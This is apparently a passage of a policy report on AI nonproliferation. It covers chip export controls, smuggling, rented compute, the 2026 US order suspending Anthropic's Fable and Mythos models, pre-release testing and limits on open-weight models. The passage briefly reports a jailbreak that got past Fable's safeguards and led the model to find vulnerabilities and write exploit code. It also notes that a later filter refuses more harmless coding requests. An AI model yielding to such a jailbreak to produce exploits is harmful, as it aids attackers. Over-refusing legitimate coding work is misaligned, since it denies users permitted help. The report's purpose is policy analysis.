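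A small group with a downloaded model has enough compute for many kinds of misuse. The AI Security Institute's full-length simulated network attacks cost about $46 each with an open-weight model. But a company that wants to serve millions of customers, or a state that wants to run hundreds of thousands of AI agents at once, still needs a very large number of chips.

### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

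US export controls on AI chips date from October 2022. Exporters check each chip's performance and the buyer's identity, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who gets a licence. Since 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a requirement that *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes as still in force.

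The US government has changed its policy several times on which chips China may buy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall within the export limits, and three months later it allowed them again. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply, and remote users of the chips must be screened, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

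Few H200s have reached China under this policy. In July a US official told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

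In early December, House and Senate leaders were ready to write stricter limits into law by adding three bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. Another would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The third would require checks on the location of exported chips.

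Smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal 2026) describes the usual route: a front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork lists a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China.

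Inspections have not always caught chip smuggling. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over servers worth at least $2.5 billion and accused the group of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 of the company's flagship servers.

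The total is probably much larger than the court cases suggest. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is nearly nine times the power of Huawei's Horinger site, and Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt.

The estimate relies partly on private data, but public trade statistics support it. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records goods by country of origin, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures. Many of these could be ordinary servers, but those shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia have an implied average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious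 trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. Until November 2026 the United States did not limit this, and cloud providers did not publish how much they rented to Chinese customers, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

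According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the working rate in the table, that many chips would take a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP of training. But they could run up to 3,000 copies of the trillion-weight model, so a customer just below the limit can use AI on a large scale without being able to train at the frontier.

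Some rented compute will escape the rule. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a customer could stay below it by renting smaller amounts from unconnected providers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media. Chips rented for those systems could also train a language model, so officials would have to know what each customer is running.

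The rule seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

### Checking where chips are

Export licences determine where a chip may go, and location verification would show whether it stayed there. The proposed Chip Security Act would allow three verification methods, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspectors could visit data centres, companies could attest to where their chips are, or the chips could respond to electronic signals (pings).

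In a ping-based check, a trusted server could send a message that only one chip can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways, so it can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key.

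The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its tracking software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia now requires some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, according to the industry commentator Nick Patience.

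Pings would miss older chips that can't respond to them. An owner could also disconnect a chip, though the missing response would give inspectors a reason to visit. Rented access is a bigger gap, because a chip that really is in Malaysia passes the check even if a Chinese developer is using it.

Chips already sold should matter less at the frontier as sales grow. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, all the chips sold so far will make up about a sixth of the total in two years. A location rule for new chips would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute fairly soon. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because a few old chips are enough to run a capable model.

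### Reporting training runs and capping clusters

Reporting rules are based on the FLOP used in a training run. Developers normally count this themselves, and cloud providers can report how many chips a customer used and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the FLOP used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

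Reporting helps a government know whom to watch, but does not stop anyone. It also misses small specialised models such as AlphaFold, which took far less compute to train than even the lower threshold in Biden's order. Any threshold fixed in FLOP soon stops covering the capability it was meant for. A developer could also split a large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees all of it. Providers can spot this only if they know who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs them to collect this information just to enforce its existing rules.

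A cap on cluster size would limit how many chips can work on one training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss building the limit into the connections between chips, though not all of them endorse the idea. Manufacturers would install the limit, and inspectors would check that nobody had removed it.

A cap of this kind could work because the chips in a training run must constantly share their results. Suppose two sites train a trillion-weight model together and exchange a two-byte correction for every weight. Each exchange moves two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection and 16 seconds over a connection a thousand times as fast. However, developers can let each site train for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. A cap would then make a large run slower and more expensive without necessarily preventing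 it.

China has been building fast links between its data centres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network connecting 40 cities that supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site. The claim comes from a vendor's blog and is not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model across 40 cities.

A cap would also have to limit total performance rather than the number of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its processors. Each has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but Huawei's system uses five times as many chips as Nvidia's and is faster overall, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. American manufacturers can install limits only in their own chips, so a cap on Huawei's clusters would need China's agreement.

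### What China can make for itself

Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 5 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. That share should rise to about 7 per cent in late December, when Epoch AI expects another building to bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

Huawei's main difficulty is producing enough chips, because it has no access to ASML's most advanced machines and lacks high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200 times this year and 100 times in 2028. China would narrow the gap much faster by buying chips abroad. The Council on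 Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei's chips are already good enough to run popular models. DeepSeek serves its V4.1 Flash model to customers on them and has published the software it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, say DeepSeek can't currently buy all the compute it needs, and think it will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

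Training on Chinese chips is harder. Switching to Huawei's chips delayed one of DeepSeek's earlier models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* attributes the difficulty to buggy, poorly documented software and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can still train on domestic chips at a higher cost. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. If so, export controls already make large training runs in China more expensive but do not prevent them.

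### Have the controls failed?

After four years of American export controls, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind the best closed models at the time. If the controls were meant to keep advanced capabilities from China, or from anyone who can download the weights, they have failed. A delay of a few months is also too short for most countries to prepare their defences.

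Supporters of the controls look at the amount of compute instead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's advantage in chips would matter more. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, serve more customers and try more experiments. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025 and China about 15.

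Both sides can be right, because a developer can match a model without having enough chips to use it widely. Neither side can say with much confidence how large the lag would have been without controls. Chinese developers have had smuggled chips, rented chips and the answers of American models to train on, so the record does not show what well-enforced controls would do. Better enforcement might also add little to the lag, since distillation and published research would still help followers.

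Chip controls may delay the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, but they can do little to keep that model from terrorists or criminals once it has been released. They are better suited to limiting how many AI systems a rival state can run, or to keeping the largest training runs in a few countries. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, these limits could last until at least 2028, provided that smuggled and rented chips do not make up the shortfall.

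The November rule and the three bills may provide a better test. If they cut off most of the smuggled and rented compute and Chinese models are still only two to four months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that chips determine the lag.

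## Demands to restrict models once they exist: release rules, export orders and bans

Once a developer has trained a model, controls on chips can no longer stop it from spreading, so a government has to act on the model itself. How much the government can do depends on when it acts. Before release, only the developer has the weights, so a regulator deals with one company and disrupts no users. After release, a company that hosts a closed model can still switch it off, but by then customers depend on it and rivals may be training on its answers. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them.

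### The 2025 rule on closed weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the destination, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, unless the weights were going to a country under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

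Open weights were exempt, because US export regulations do not apply to published software and technology. The threshold also rose with the most advanced open-weight model, as the National Law Review explains. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exporters of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer have needed a licence. Someone who trained a published model further would have needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a quarter of the compute behind the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher (7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example).

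The exemption made sense, since licensing the export of something that anyone can download achieves little. But the rule compared models by training compute rather than capability. If catch-up progress is 10, an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match that closed model a year later, and the closed model's weights would still need a licence. The exemption also left a large gap, because a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign buyer could have published them without one.

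The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation. When the government wanted to restrict a particular model a year later, it had no export category specifically for model weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

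On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

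Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which generally publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a capability that people could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have feared that a similar trick would unlock Mythos's stronger abilities. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had both raised concerns. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

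Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion matters most for nonproliferation, because a jailbreak adds little if a free model can already do the same.

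The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but Fable 5 stayed off (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

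On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Fable's users regained access on 1 July.

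Meanwhile, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them. The weights came out on 16 June, according to both Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and Z.ai's release notes, *New Released* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser date the open release to 13 June, the day after the order, but Willison reports that only paying subscribers got the model that day.

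Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the order, but the order can have affected only its timing and marketing, because a model with 753 billion weights can't be trained in a few days. The sequence still illustrates the limits of such an order. The US government could withdraw the strongest American model worldwide on a Friday evening, but it could not stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.2, a weaker model about as good at cyberattack tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, the following Tuesday.

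### Whether access is an export

The order's legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials have often used these letters for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and notes that Anthropic was the only AI company to receive such an order, months after the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. That led some people to suspect that the government was singling Anthropic out.

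Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal question in detail. The regulation the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. For people inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country.

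The dispute is over what counts as a release. A person using a hosted model sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department's own export bureau stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. However, giving a foreigner access that allows them to copy the weights probably is a release.

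The government's best reply is that rivals can distil a model from its answers. The essay compares this to turning compiled software back into readable code, which engineers can do with much effort. The regulations still exclude compiled software from deemed exports, so by the same reasoning the possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release. This is a fair reading of the rules, but the comparison makes distillation sound harder than it is, since AI companies do it routinely.

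The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the department lifted it a week later. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to the Commerce Secretary, had already described the order as an important new use of export powers. Anyone who wants governments to be able to restrict hosted models should ask for a law that clearly covers access and gives companies time to check who their customers are. Without that time, the next order will probably shut out everyone again.

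### Testing with a power to block

Governments have the most control over a model before its release. They can examine it while its developer still has the only copies, and if they refuse to allow its release, no existing users lose access.

The United States has moved towards such a system without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber abilities. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI complained that reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

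By October the arrangement amounted to what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls "de facto" licensing. The government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with other governments. This makes it hard to judge whether the reviews catch anything dangerous or whether officials treat companies equally.

Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. In June it warned that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic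 risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The standard is easier to defend for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw if serious problems appear in the first weeks. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so a sensible law would let regulators block publication on weaker evidence. American courts may object if they regard weights as a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes that question as unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

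A country that can block a model's release can also only delay access to what the model can do. If American regulators held back a closed model with a new hacking skill, the skill would become available once a developer elsewhere published a comparable model, which has recently taken between four and seven months. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the length of the delay depends largely on what China requires of its developers.

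China already requires every AI service offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite this against the claim that American caution would leave China racing ahead unregulated. They are right that Chinese companies are regulated, but the review applies to services for the public and comes with controls on content, and it has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of very capable models.

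GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back a model. In mid-August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners could try the model in controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but according to the model card, its cyber skills developed faster than the company expected.

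Two weeks gave the partners time to fix some of the flaws the model had found, but it was not much time for everyone else, since security researchers commonly allow a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The model card now shows about 410,000 downloads in the past month and 37 compressed versions. Some of those downloads are automated or repeated, but there are far too many copies to recall.

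Still, the delay shows that a Chinese company will hold back a model for safety reasons, at least briefly and on its own terms. A demand that all developers wait, say, three months before publishing a model above an agreed level of hacking skill would extend what one of them has already done. It would need a test that both governments trust, for which there is a partial precedent. In July, American and British government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 exploitation tasks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The institutes could therefore tell a worrying model from a less worrying one, but they didn't need China to agree on what the results should mean.

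### What a government can do about published models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A public download cannot be one, because anyone with a copy can supply others. The remaining candidates are unpublished weights, the chips needed to train the next model, and large-scale hosting.

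Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. An industry campaign opposed the restrictions. Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but says they should not be exempt from safety requirements.

The most developed proposal for restricting the use of Chinese models comes from a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Their report found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb,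 DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the examples.

They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison is partly apt, because companies build products around a model and may find it expensive to replace. However, a downloaded model can run on a company's own machines without connecting to its developer. The more serious worry is a hidden flaw in the model itself, which the report warns ordinary tests may miss.

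A procurement ban is easy to enforce because the government chooses its own contractors. It protects federal systems from unsafe models but doesn't stop criminals from getting capable ones, so it hardly counts as nonproliferation.

Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, but not what they may download from it. The department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware describes GLM-5.2 as developed entirely on Chinese hardware and software. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such warnings may influence careful companies, but attackers have no reason to heed them.

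Requiring hosting companies to act would do more to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.5 terabytes, too much for a home computer, so most users pay a company to run it. Willison counted nine providers offering it through a single marketplace the day after the weights came out. Governments could require such companies to check large customers, keep records and cut off obvious attackers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that miss their targets, argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act.

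These duties on hosting companies would catch careless criminals, and perhaps some careful ones. A determined group could rent a bare server and install the weights itself, or use a host in a country without such rules. Within about a year, a gaming computer may be enough to run the model, and attackers would then not need a host.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that Chinese models face the same safety tests as any others. Regulators could download open-weight models and test them without the developer's cooperation, and could forbid American hosts to offer a model until it passed. This would meaningfully restrict legitimate business use but only weakly restrict everyone else.

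The United States could also stop its own developers from publishing weights. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every customer, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Chinese developers have already published better models than Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, so an American ban would, for now, mostly remove models that attackers have no particular reason to choose.

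### What a restriction on open weights would cost

A ban on open weights would delay the spread of capabilities but give up substantial benefits. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open weights with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. Scientists can look inside an open-weight model and change it, which a closed service does not allow.

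Open weights also bring down prices. In June most hosts charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5 and $25 for recent Claude Opus models. GLM-5.2 uses more tokens per task than other leading open-weight models, so the saving per task may be smaller. The House committee chairs themselves cite cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons for adopting Chinese models.

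Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's test agents because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. This is a good reason not to assume that every copy of a hacking-capable model makes the world less safe. Closed developers could meet much of the need by giving vetted defenders faster access, but those defenders would still depend on the developers' approval.

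In June, one government's order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people overnight, which gave foreign governments and companies another reason to want models that nobody can switch off. Singapore had already based its national model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the United Arab Emirates had done the same with one of its models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth can't be a reaction to an order made in June.

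A country that relies on Chinese models for independence can keep those it has downloaded, but it needs someone to publish new ones. The Chinese government is considering restrictions on open release, according to Park's *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses what an end to such releases would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to have AI that others do not control.

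If Beijing did stop Chinese open-weight releases, it would probably slow the spread of dangerous skills more than any of the American measures described here. The best remaining open-weight model would be Ergo, and open-weight models' lag in general ability would rise from about three months to about six. But the House committee chairs also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own. Those models would give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones, but attackers could download them too.

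## The objection that the genie is out of the bottle

Nobody can recall a published model, and some people conclude that restricting AI is hopeless. The best-known image for this view comes from the investor Warren Buffett. Axios' *Warren Buffett* (2024) reports that at his company's annual meeting in May 2024, he described nuclear weapons as a genie that he didn't know how to get back in the bottle. Quartz quotes him as saying that AI was "part way out of the bottle" and "gonna be done by somebody". In a later television interview, reported in Yahoo Finance's *Warren Buffett Compares AI Risks To Those Posed By Nuclear Weapons*, he said that the genie was out and that AI's developers, unlike Columbus, cannot turn back.

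Buffett meant this as a warning, but others use the same idea as a reason not to restrict AI. The objection combines three claims: that people cannot unlearn how to build AI, that nobody can recall a released model, and that if one party doesn't build AI, another will. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Knowledge cannot be unlearned

According to this objection, knowledge never disappears once many people have written it down and copied it, and anyone with that knowledge can build the technology again. If so, a society could delay a technology but never get rid of it.

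The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, accept the first premise but reject the second. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, symbols or computer files, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by working with someone skilled or by trial and error. Tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die, unless they have trained successors. If bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, engineers would still have the documents after a break of about two generations, but not the skills. They would have to reinvent much of the weapon, and in that limited sense it would have been uninvented.

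Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, shows that physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb by early 1943 and expected the rest to be fairly easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. They had to learn to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and detonate a shell of explosive at every point almost simultaneously.

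MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers' simulation programs had as many as a million lines of code but left out important parts of the physics. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the test's yield came within 25 per cent of it.

Copying a bomb was also slow. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave his contacts a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

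Their article gives several reasons not to overstate the argument. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or from work with conventional explosives, and might settle for a crude device. An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s also counts against the argument. According to Nautilus, the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design a credible one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but only on paper, so they didn't have to do the casting and machining that had taken so much work at Los Alamos.

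The argument applies poorly to AI. Model weights are a computer file, so they count as explicit knowledge by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Soviet engineers who had Fuchs's description of the bomb still had to build one, whereas a downloaded model is already finished.

Training the next model takes tacit knowledge, which Z.ai's staff, for example, have built up over years. But thousands of engineers at competing companies in at least two countries practise these skills every day, and nearly all of them could resume after a halt of a few years. A model that can write and debug code also supplies some of these skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, and in AI it probably delays followers without stopping them.

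People will not forget how to build AI, but this alone does not make restrictions futile. Much of the knowledge behind the bomb has been public for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. Common Dreams points out that people can abandon an idea without forgetting it. The physicist Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs is still public, but nobody is carrying it out. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes disarmament as taking apart a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for, so loss of skill is only one part of it.

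Some advocates of disarmament see the lasting knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons as an advantage. They argue that if every state could rebuild its weapons, none would gain much by cheating. Foreign Policy In Focus calls this "virtual deterrence" and cites the concern that former nuclear powers might find the skills very hard to relearn.

### Released models cannot be recalled

The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes this argument and rejects it. He replies that governments ban guns, pirated films and child abuse images even though some people break the law, and that a ban on a dangerous model could apply to the sites that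 distribute it and the cloud companies that run it.

A ban on a published model would probably work much like the laws against film piracy, since films and models are both files. Those laws keep pirated films off mainstream services but have not made them hard to find. A ban on a model would probably deter most businesses, but not a terrorist group that needs only one copy. Guns are a weak comparison, because every criminal needs a gun, while one surviving copy of a model can be copied for all of them.

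Peng is therefore right about weights that are already published, at least where the worry is misuse by determined people. His argument does not apply to models that are unbuilt or whose weights only the developer holds. According to MacCarthy, in August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of a model called Muse Spark 1.2. Until it did, a government with the legal power could have stopped publication, no matter how many older models were already in circulation.

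AI comes as a series of models, each under someone's control before its release. The genie metaphor is misleading because it treats AI as a single thing that is either in the bottle or out of it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, demands that governments ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The number of people who have downloaded GLM-5.3 is no answer to that demand, because GLM-5.3 is not superintelligence.

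Past releases do make it easier to build later systems. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2, for example, and anyone else is free to do the same. Starting from a published model takes less compute and skill than starting from nothing. A ban on systems slightly better than today's open-weight models would therefore be hard to enforce, but most people still can't build a system that needs a much larger training run.

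### If one party abstains, another will build

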